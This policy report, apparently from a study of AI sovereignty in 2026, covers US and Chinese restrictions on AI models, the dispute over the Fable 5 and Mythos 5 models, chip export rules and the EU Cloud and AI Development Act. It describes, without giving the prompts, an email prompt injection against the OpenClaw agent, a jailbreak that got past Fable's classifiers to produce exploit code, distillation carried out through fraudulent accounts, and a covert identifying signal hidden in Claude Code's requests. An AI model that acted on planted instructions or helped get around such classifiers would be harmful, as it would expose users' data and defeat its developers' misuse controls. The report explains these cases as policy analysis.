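Section 1532 covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek but does not mention a DeepSeek model that an American company has modified and renamed, which leaves an obvious way around the ban. Section 1651 would close this gap by also prohibiting "derivative models". Zhou describes these as models whose weights, parameters or training outputs derive substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning (training it further on new examples), quantization (storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines), merging (combining the weights of several models) or distillation.

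Suppose a company in Ohio downloads Qwen, fine-tunes it on insurance claims and sells the result as a program that summarizes documents. The company's servers are in Ohio, and Alibaba receives nothing. Today the Air Force could buy the program, unless the Secretary of Defense had issued guidance against Alibaba's models. Section 1651 would prohibit that purchase. The China FIREWALL Act would bar all federal agencies from buying the program, apart from the exceptions, and would require agencies that already had it to remove it. The company could still sell it to hospitals and banks, but it would have to maintain a second version for the government, give up its government customers or replace Qwen altogether. Zhou expects many suppliers to the government to use fewer Chinese models.

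Proving that a model is a derivative would be easy in some cases and close to impossible in others. Anyone can download the original weights, and fine-tuning and quantization usually change them only slightly, so an inspector who has the model's weights can compare the two files. Merging the model with others makes that comparison less clear, and a company that sells access to a hosted model does not normally hand over its weights.

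Distillation is the hardest case, because the new model may share no weights with the old one and may have a different internal design. An inspector can then only compare how the two models answer. Similar answers prove little if, as the American agencies allege, the Chinese models themselves learned from Claude and GPT, because a model that sounds like DeepSeek may have learned either from DeepSeek or from the same American model that DeepSeek learned from. The company that built it may not know either, since it could have bought training text without being told that a Chinese model wrote some of it. By the agencies' account, Kimi K3 would count as a derivative of Claude if the Senate's definition also covered American models.

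In practice, agencies would have to rely on suppliers' declarations and records. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much American use of Chinese models is already hard to track, and it grouped some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running".

### OpenClaw in Chinese state offices

In March 2026, China restricted the use of OpenClaw, an AI agent that many Chinese companies were promoting. Launched in November 2025, OpenClaw clears inboxes, books restaurants and checks people in for flights, often on instructions sent through a messaging app. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* reports that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices against installing it on office devices. Some notices required employees to get approval first. Others banned it outright, even on personal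 phones that used the office network, and one person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel.

The security worry was that OpenClaw has access to private data, reads material from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker who plants instructions in an email might therefore get the agent to read confidential files and send them elsewhere. This danger does not depend on who made the agent or whether its model is American or Chinese.

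Officials also did not try to drive OpenClaw out of the country as a foreign product. Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax were offering their own versions of it, and local governments from Shenzhen to Wuxi were promising millions of yuan in subsidies to companies that built on it. Beijing was keeping a risky type of program away from sensitive offices, which many Western security departments would consider an ordinary precaution.

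### The hidden code in Claude Code

Suspicion of an American supplier was much more prominent in the dispute over Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Claude Code works in a developer's files and sends requests to the Claude models on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic does not serve users in China or Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, so Chinese developers reach Claude Code through proxies, servers that disguise where a request comes from.

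On 30 June 2026 a Reddit user reported finding concealed code in Claude Code. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code after an alleged hidden China-detection backdoor* describes how it reportedly worked. When Claude Code detected a proxy, it checked whether the computer's time zone was that of Shanghai or Urumqi and compared the proxy's address with a built-in list of Chinese domains and AI laboratories, including Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance. It then hid the result in the standing instructions sent with each request to the model, by changing the date format and swapping a punctuation mark. The user would see nothing unusual, but Anthropic's servers could read the signal. The code had arrived on 2 April with version 2.1.91, and the release notes did not mention it.

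Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, acknowledged the mechanism and called it "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had been meaning to remove it and had done so on 1 July, the day after the Reddit post.

A week later, on 8 July, a vulnerability-sharing platform belonging to China's industry ministry publicly warned of a serious "security backdoor" in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 of Claude Code, as reported in MLex's *China cybersecurity unit warns against Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026). The ministry found that the program could send users' locations and identity markers to remote servers without their consent, according to Caixin's *Business Brief (July 9)* (2026). It advised users to uninstall those versions or update to a newer one. The warning concerned a defect, and users who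 updated could keep using the program.

Anthropic rejected the word "backdoor" and described the code as a measure against abuse. The code was a backdoor if the word covers any hidden behaviour that serves someone other than the user, but most people will imagine something worse, such as a way to take over the computer or copy its files. eWeek's *China's Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026) points out that no public independent audit has found that the code could do either. The published findings also do not show that the American government asked for the code or received its results.

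The episode still gives Chinese officials a better example than most theoretical warnings. An American company secretly sorted its users by their apparent connection to China, using a program that many of them had allowed into their source code. The American agencies' September advisory gave officials another argument, because a company that follows it will secretly give worse answers to users it suspects of distillation. A Chinese engineer wrongly suspected would have no way of knowing that the code he received had been made worse.

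### Alibaba's ban and the relay services

Alibaba went further than the ministry by putting Claude Code on its list of high-risk software and barring employees from using it from 10 July. The decision became public before the official warning. An insider said staff would also have to uninstall Anthropic's models and switch to Qoder, Alibaba's own coding agent, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026).

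Alibaba had particular reasons to dislike being identified. On 10 June Anthropic had written to the leaders of the US Senate Banking Committee to accuse operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude's abilities. Anthropic alleged that these accounts had exchanged 28.8 million messages with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba denied wrongdoing. It is unclear whether the hidden signal helped Anthropic to produce these figures, but Alibaba could reasonably fear that any information Claude Code collected about its staff would appear in another letter to Congress.

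*Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code* (Chen, 2026) quotes an AI expert, Guo Tao, who gave a similar explanation. Alibaba had encouraged its programmers to use foreign tools as well as Chinese ones, but after the accusation and the suspension of many Chinese users' accounts, it concluded that outsiders might obtain its research data or trace the data back to the company. The ban also moved thousands of programmers to a product that Alibaba sells, so it served the company's commercial interests whatever the security risk.

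The dispute has also put pressure on the relay services that resell access to foreign models in China. American companies are trying to shut them out because distillers use the same proxies as ordinary programmers, and Anthropic closed many Chinese users' accounts in June without notice. The relays also face legal risk in China, where the 2023 rules on generative AI impose duties on anyone who offers such a service to the public, including through another company's interface, and let the authorities block foreign services that do not comply. Because a relay's operator can see everything that passes through it, a programmer who uses one to reach Claude may be sending his employer's source code to an unknown reseller as well as to Anthropic.

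## The case for keeping powerful models out of foreign hands

Anthropic chose on its own not to serve users in China. In June 2026 the US government went further and required a licence before any foreigner, anywhere, could use the company's two most capable models. The argument for this is that if a model can find an unknown flaw in widely used software and write code to exploit it, anyone with access to the model can break into computers that run the software. Access is then a kind of weapon, and states have long required licences to export weapons and civilian goods with military uses. On this view, a company shouldn't decide alone which foreigners may use such a model.

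Anthropic accepts the factual part of this argument. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it rates its Mythos 5 model above every other model, and above all but the best human experts, at finding and exploiting flaws. But defenders need the same ability to find flaws so they can repair them, and many defenders are foreign. By early June about 200 organizations had access to Mythos, including 150 that Anthropic had just added in 15 countries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). A state that controls the model as a weapon therefore also has to decide whether friendly countries can use it.

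### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Techniques for getting around such safeguards are called jailbreaks. Someone who got around all of Fable's safeguards would have roughly the abilities of Mythos.

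Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with his concerns, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence to export either model to any country or to give access to any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil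 penalties". By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Even checking passports at login would not have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies build models into internal tools and automated agents. A company in Texas could therefore have broken the order if one foreign programmer had used a tool that sent requests to Fable in the background.

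### The administration's reasons

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Trump's adviser David Sacks emphasized the jailbreak instead. According to Fortune (2026), he said that a trusted partner of both sides had found it and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that the government had imposed the controls reluctantly after "begging them for hours" to cooperate.

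Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that officials feared a Chinese group had already gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group, how it got in or how the White House found out.

A nationality rule makes more sense as a response to Chinese access than to a jailbreak, which would work just as well for an American criminal. If a Chinese group had reached Mythos, it would not have needed a jailbreak to get past Fable's guardrails. Chinese access would be the strongest reason for the order, but it has the least public evidence behind it.

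### What Anthropic disputed

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws Anthropic had seen were minor and already known. The US government, the UK's AI safety institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, and none had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases. It also maintained that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

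The company wanted governments to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent process and technical standards of proof.

Anthropic later tested how much the Amazon technique had added. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws as Fable. All eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but it had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and both could check it themselves.

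The tests show that this jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new, but they can't show how much the next one would help. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks. The two sides therefore disagreed about how much evidence a recall should require. The administration thought it was enough that the safeguards had a flaw and the company was unwilling to act on it, while Anthropic wanted evidence that the flaw led to something dangerous.

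### The security experts' letter

On 14 June Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and other security specialists published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. More than 80 people, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed by the time Freifeld and Shepardson reported on it. SC Media later put the number above 100. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the signatories as senior American and allied experts.

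They argued that the jailbreak only allowed secure code review, which defenders do every day, and that several other models could do the same work. They called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

Stamos said in an interview that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The letter is therefore more persuasive about Fable than about Mythos, though the signatories wanted the government to lift the restrictions on both.

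### Is using a model an export?

The order also raised a legal question new to American export law. Lutnick used an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department confidentially tell a single company that it needs a licence. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, he relied on a regulation about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied his order to foreigners of every nationality, so the licence requirement covered a German hospital as well as the Chinese army. He also relied on a 2018 law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used that power.

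Exporting normally means sending an item abroad, but releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export". Someone who uses Fable, however, receives answers to prompts, not the model's weights. Harvard Law Review points out that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's definition of a deemed export even leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

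The government's best reply is probably that access to a model's answers makes distillation possible. But the department has also said that theoretical access to a technology is not a release of it, so this reply is hard to defend.

Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter dated 18 June asking the department whether it had followed the consultation and public notice procedures in the 2018 law. Five days later, the company Legion Legaltech sued. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

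### How the models came back

The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organizations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the exemption covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, and Lutnick could change the list at any time. Foreign engineers' access therefore now depended on their employer rather than their nationality. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

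On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It was already doing some of this. Steptoe, a law firm, describes promises of this kind as conditions of Fable's return. If so, the order gave the government a say over future releases, which may matter more than the 18 days Fable was unavailable.

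Anthropic's foreign partners did not regain access to Mythos when the licence requirement ended, and the company said only that it was working with the government to restore it. The EU had negotiated access for its cybersecurity agency just before the order. In September, two unofficial customer guides, eesel AI's *Claude Mythos 5.1* and mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, still described the next version as limited to US organizations.

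Anthropic offers the current version of Mythos to security teams and life scientists it has vetted, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, the company keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Anthropic lists no nationality requirement on the page, but it doesn't promise that foreign organizations can qualify. Anyone it turns down can still use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards.

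### Beijing considers its own limits

Chinese officials were discussing similar restrictions that summer. In the month or so before 8 July, the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to three unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The talks covered both closed and more open models, though the limits might apply only to future ones. Officials also discussed making it an offence under the national security law to steal or leak AI technology, and restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups.

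The details were undecided, but Chinese legal experts had sketched a possible scheme at a roundtable in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice with the authorities. More advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or restricted to use inside China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the discussion, which suggests official interest but does not make the scheme government policy.

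Two of the people said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. This fear is a good reason to repair Chinese software and perhaps to build a Chinese Mythos, but it does less to explain why foreigners should lose access to Chinese models. Judging by its other actions in 2026, Beijing seems to regard advanced AI as a national asset that it should not let go. In April it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, and in June it tightened control over overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data.

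The plan had apparently not become a rule by late November, when the House committees' report on Chinese models still said that Beijing had reportedly considered such limits. Any limit on open-weight models would have to come before their release.

### Chips in other countries' data centres

A government can also try to stop a rival from building powerful models. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Since November 2023 it has also required a licence to sell advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, as Greenberg Traurig explains. Selling them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, requires a licence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated the requirement in guidance on 31 May 2026.

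But the subsidiary could rent the chips. If a Malaysian or Singaporean company owned them, Chinese engineers could use them over the internet without any chips being exported to China. American officials were particularly concerned about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese firms. Investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips into China.

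The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on 16 November to make it harder for China to gain indirect access to American AI. The rule took effect immediately, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

| Situation | What the seller or data centre must do | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips go to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever it operates | The seller needs a licence | November 2023 |
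| Advanced chips go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The seller needs a licence under new, stricter terms | 16 November 2026, with 90 days to obtain licences for pending or ongoing sales |
| An overseas data centre serves companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba or certain other countries | The data centre must identify its end users | 16 November 2026 |

Lutnick chose the five countries because he saw a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. The 90 days run until mid-February 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says the rule's other restrictions apply to data centres in countries under US arms embargoes, but the passage he quotes from the rule is about companies headquartered in those countries, wherever they rent computing power. Chip sellers and data centres must check who directly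 or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

The rule gives the department a way around the legal problem it had with Anthropic. Selling a chip to a data centre abroad is certainly an export, so the department can attach conditions to the sale, even though using the chip remotely, like using a model remotely, is not clearly an export. The House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access.

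American policy on chips has loosened as well as tightened. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began reviewing applications case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). So in June a French programmer couldn't use Fable, even though a Chinese company could apply to buy powerful chips under the relaxed policy.

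### What a restriction buys if substitutes exist

The most serious objection to withholding a model is that foreigners can use another one. This objection is decisive for the task in Amazon's report, because Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American order could switch off, could also do it. The German Marshall Fund notes that Chinese models reportedly match most of what Fable 5 does, but it doesn't expect them to reach the level of Mythos 5 soon. Stamos says even the American rivals could not yet carry out the same autonomous attacks. Restricting Mythos therefore kept a scarce capability out of foreign hands, while restricting Fable mostly sent foreign customers to other models.

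Even Mythos's advantage is temporary. In August more than 100 organizations signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter warning of a "limited window" before AI-enabled attacks become much more common. Anthropic's test results suggest that such a window can be short. By late November its more widely available Opus 5.5, with safeguards off, outperformed September's restricted Mythos 5.1 at rediscovering known software flaws (81.3 percent against 78.3) and on a broader hacking test (67.6 against 61.7). Competitors may need longer to catch up, but the lead will probably last months rather than years.

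A lead of months can still be valuable if defenders use it to find and patch flaws before attackers have comparable tools. This is the best argument for restricting Mythos, but it is also a good argument against doing so by nationality, because hospitals, banks and power companies around the world run much of the same software. Foreign organizations had joined Glasswing to help repair that software. The June order took Mythos away from all of them, and at first from American defenders too. A list of approved organizations preserves more of the benefit if it includes foreign ones. But each added organization gives intruders another place to steal access, so the list can't grow without limit.

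The German Marshall Fund proposes that allies decide together who gets access to powerful models. The United States leads in models, but Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry. Existing international export control groups work by consensus and update their lists slowly, so the Fund suggests a smaller coalition with common rules on access. This would keep out adversaries without treating all foreigners as adversaries, though the members would have to agree on whom to trust.

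Withholding a model may also delay the development of foreign substitutes. If the American agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, foreign access to an American model helped produce a Chinese model that makes later restrictions less useful. A licence rule might not have prevented this, because distillers already used false accounts and relay services to hide, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign even when it had to.

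## The case for national control of computing power

Supporters of compute sovereignty argue that a country should not run its hospitals and ministries on computers that another government can search or switch off. The June order against Anthropic led to two models being withdrawn worldwide within an evening. A country with its own data centres and cloud services would have lost those models too, but it could have run a different model on machines that no foreign company controlled.

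The European Commission's draft regulation, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), is the most ambitious attempt to turn this argument into law. The Commission published it on 3 June, nine days before the order, as part of a technology sovereignty package that also covers chips and open-source software. The Commission was therefore already preparing for a cut-off when the order came.

Three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to the European Commission. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission fears that a foreign government could use its own law to obtain data from these companies or make them degrade a service. Such a government could also threaten to do so to win an unrelated dispute.

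Spying and cut-offs need different remedies. To prevent spying, a hospital needs a supplier that foreign courts and agencies cannot compel to hand over data, but to survive a cut-off it needs hardware and software that keep working without the supplier's help. Renting an American company's servers in Frankfurt does not meet either need.

### Four levels of assurance

The Act would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". A provider at one level must also meet the requirements of every level below it. The table is based on the summary in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), from the law firm Covington.

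| Level | Main requirements | Can a foreign-controlled provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure, assets and customer data in the EU | Yes, if it guarantees that it does not have to report unexploited software flaws to a foreign government |
| 2 | All operating staff and equipment in the EU; an EU cloud security certificate; a full list of software components, with source code audits of foreign ones | Yes, if it takes measures to keep the service running, prevent foreign access to data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls |
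| 3 | Ownership and control in the EU | Only if the Commission has approved its home country |
| 4 | A "high" cybersecurity certificate; effective control of all software components, with no foreign control over their design or maintenance | No |

The level 1 condition affects Chinese companies most. Chinese-controlled providers would probably fail even this lowest level, because since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report newly found flaws to its industry ministry.

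A ministry that pays for access to a hosted model is buying a cloud service under the Act. But the Act's definition of a cloud service excludes the model, so the levels depend on who runs the machines and who controls the surrounding software. A French company could offer a Chinese open-weight model from its own data centre, and the model's origin would not lower the company's level.

### Who decides which level applies

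Providers assess themselves for level 1 and publish a statement that they comply. For the other levels, they must pay an independent auditor, whose fee cannot depend on the result, and submit to a review every year. The authority in the country where the provider has its head office then recognizes the level for the whole EU. Authorities in other countries can object, and the Commission settles disputes they cannot resolve.

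National governments and EU bodies would decide how much assurance each public activity needs. They would have to consider how sensitive the data is and how much harm foreign access or an interruption could do. Their first assessments would be due within a year of the law entering into force, and they would repeat them at least every two years. The Commission would set the method and could overrule a government that chose an unsuitable level. If an assessment required a public body to switch to another service, the body would have at most 12 months to do so.

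The Commission expects public services to need the highest levels, 3 and 4, only in "some specific cases". Activities that contribute to preserving public order, in fields such as health, energy, transport, defence and policing, need level 2, 3 or 4. Other activities need level 1. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* identifies defence and national security as the most likely candidates for level 4. The share of services at each level will depend on the governments' assessments. A public hospital might need level 2 or 3 for patients' records and only level 1 for its website.

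Public bodies could also buy an unrecognized service if no adequate alternative existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. Because three foreign companies hold most of the market, many buyers might try to use these exceptions.

*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026), written for the think tank Open Future, argues that the Act describes dependence on foreign providers as a problem of sovereignty but treats it like an ordinary information security risk. It therefore expects the Act to preserve the status quo. This criticism is persuasive for level 1, which large American companies with European data centres could probably meet without losing many customers. The Act's preference for European technology is also modest. Buyers of innovative cloud and AI services would have to reward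 bidders who strengthen Europe's industry, but the suggested maximum is 15 points out of 120, according to Inside Global Tech.

### American law at the upper levels

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal demand, even if the data is stored abroad, as when an American company keeps a hospital's records in Dublin. The law mainly serves criminal investigations, and investigators generally need a judge's warrant to read the contents of stored files, so it does not authorize mass spying. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is closer to what Europeans fear. Congress wrote it to let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants.

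American providers could still qualify for level 2 if they took measures to prevent foreign access. A provider cannot exempt itself by contract from its own country's law, but it can encrypt stored files with a key that only the customer holds, which leaves it little to hand over. Such encryption protects an archive better than data processed by an AI service, which normally has to read it unencrypted. Level 2 leaves room for the "sovereign" versions of cloud services now on sale, although the Commission writes that they do not solve the problems of foreign law and possible disruption.

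At level 3 the provider's home country matters as well. The Commission may open this level to companies from a foreign country only if that country meets six conditions:

- The EU has accepted its protection of personal data as adequate.
- It has no power over providers that conflicts with EU rules on lawful access to non-personal data.
- It cannot compel providers to degrade or interrupt a service, or to enforce sanctions that EU or national law does not recognize.
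- It has no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology.
- It keeps its market open to European cloud services.
- It gives European providers equal access to its public contracts.

The United States would struggle to meet several of these conditions. The CLOUD Act makes the condition on data access hard to meet. The June order did what the conditions on disruption and state-of-the-art technology are meant to prevent, and lifting it did not remove the powers behind it. The Commission would also have to consider that the EU's decision on American data protection covers only companies that have joined a certification programme. American cloud companies cannot fix these problems by reorganizing, because only Washington can change the law.

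Approving the country would only allow its providers to undergo the level 3 audit. FleishmanHillard's *Beyond the headlines* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, reports doubts that the large American companies could pass it while the CLOUD Act applies to them. Level 4 excludes these companies. Some people doubt that even a European provider could reach level 4 without control over chips.

France has already tried something similar. Under its SecNumCloud scheme, government projects with sensitive data must in practice use a provider that passes tests of immunity from American law. The French companies S3NS and Bleu sell cloud services built on Google's and Microsoft's technology, respectively. The French cybersecurity agency has acknowledged that a French legal structure offers limited protection to a company that still depends on American technology. Hogan Lovells sees level 4's requirement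 to control all software as an attempt to address this weakness.

The EU tried to include similar immunity rules in its voluntary cloud security certificate but dropped them because member states could not agree. Those governments must now decide whether to make such rules binding.

### Where the bill stands

As of early December 2026, the Act was still a proposal. *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'* (Cattan, 2026) describes a draft report by the two members jointly responsible for preparing the Parliament's position. They want more consistent risk assessments, stronger audits and fewer loopholes. They would also require public bodies to justify choosing closed software over open-source software. Under the Commission's draft, AI support centres would have to speed up the use of AI according to an "AI first" principle. The two members want the centres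 to promote AI only where it is demonstrably suitable, secure and proportionate to the user's needs.

The Council, which represents the national governments, has drafted two sets of amendments under its Irish presidency but has not published them. The Parliament and the Council must agree on one text before the Act can become law. Governments would then have a year for their assessments, and public bodies would have up to another year to move, so some sensitive services could stay with their present suppliers for two years after the law took effect.

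### The French council's reading of June

The French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, responded to the June order within three days. Its *Dependence Day?* (2026) said that the kill switch was no longer hypothetical. Earlier cut-offs had been quieter and aimed at particular targets, and the Council saw the order as an unprecedented step towards making cut-offs normal. It also feared that AI was changing from a mass-market product into a scarce resource controlled by a few companies.

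The Council wanted Europe to build up the supply of European AI and the demand for it. In its view, Europe should have enough computing power for its own developers, keep American companies from taking all of it, recruit engineers from abroad and do its own research on frontier models.

Fable's return eased concerns about that order, but not about the power to issue another. The Council was less convincing about the motive when it argued that a revived story about "existential risk" (the danger that AI could destroy humanity) was being used to justify restricting access to the best models. American officials had talked about more ordinary security concerns, such as foreign military intelligence and a way around Fable's safeguards.

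The Act's four levels would not have kept Fable available because they do not give Europe a right to anyone's model. Another part of the Act comes closer to what the Council wants by giving selected frontier AI projects access to public computing power. But Europe would still have to produce a model good enough to replace Fable.

### Europe's computing power and money

People often put Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at about 5% and America's at about 80%. The best-known data behind such estimates comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China about 15%, leaving roughly 10% for everyone else. That is consistent with 5% for Europe, but the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing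 capacity, so the shares are rough.

The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. If the EU's AI computing grew at the same rate and capacity elsewhere stayed constant, a 5% share would become about 14%, but capacity elsewhere will grow too. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. That same month Amazon said it expected to invest about $100 billion in 2025 alone, mostly in AI for its cloud business.

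These numbers are discouraging for anyone who wants Europe to train frontier models, but they matter less for keeping a ministry running. EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, notes that using a trained model takes fewer resources than training one. Small language models run on ordinary computers, and large ones can run on powerful local servers. A government could therefore secure its essential services without matching American spending if it accepted models that were not always the best available.

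The Commission's first sovereign cloud tender shows that companies are willing to sell such services. In April 2026, the Commission awarded a €180 million contract to four providers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system*. Bidders received an assurance level and an overall sovereignty score. The Commission had to publish an explanation of its criteria after people questioned how it had applied them.

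The contract equals less than 0.1% of the €264 billion that the Commission estimates the EU spends each year on American proprietary IT products and services. The Act would also let the Commission buy cloud services jointly for public bodies across Europe. The Commission expects a fee of about 2% to cover the scheme's running costs of €6 million a year, which implies purchases of roughly €300 million a year. Purchases on that scale could help a few European providers grow but would not change the market on their own.

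India's programme puts subsidies ahead of restrictions on suppliers. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, about $1.25 billion, over five years. Private companies own most of the chips, and the government helps researchers and start-ups pay to use them. By late 2025 the programme offered more than 38,000 chips at an average of about ₹65 an hour, less than a dollar. This makes computing affordable sooner than the EU's system of audits and assessments can. But the chips are mostly American, so India still needs US permission to buy more. The subsidy also does not prevent an Indian hospital from sending its data to an American cloud.

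### Why companies resist

EPRS found that several European organizations support the Act, while the critics who call it discriminatory are mostly non-European. One of these critics is CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) sets out its position. CCIA's members have the most to lose, but European companies also have practical reasons to object.

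Moving to another provider is expensive. A company that has built its programs around Amazon's databases may have to rewrite them, retrain its staff and run two systems during the change. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* asked the Commission to include these costs in its main summary because of their effect on the total. The board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, had rejected an earlier version before letting the proposal proceed in May.

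The Act as proposed would not require private hospitals, banks and power companies to switch cloud services. They may assess their cloud services voluntarily, but the Commission could later make assessments and protective measures compulsory in critical sectors. A bank might therefore object now to avoid an expensive duty later, especially if no European service offered the same tools.

The rules would also require European cloud companies to pay for audits, document every software component and keep any subsidiaries outside the EU legally and technically separate. A European provider that sells in America or uses American software could find level 4 as hard to reach as its foreign competitors do. Inside Global Tech warns that public bodies may also put off moving to the cloud until they know which level they need, which would delay the sales that the Act is supposed to create.

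Other European companies want stricter rules. Eurosmart (2026), which represents the digital security industry, strongly supports the Act's aims and proposes amendments to protect the integrity of the levels. Its members sell security products, so they could gain from tougher requirements. The division among European companies depends largely on whether they would have to buy sovereign services or hope to sell them.

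### American chips and a Chinese model

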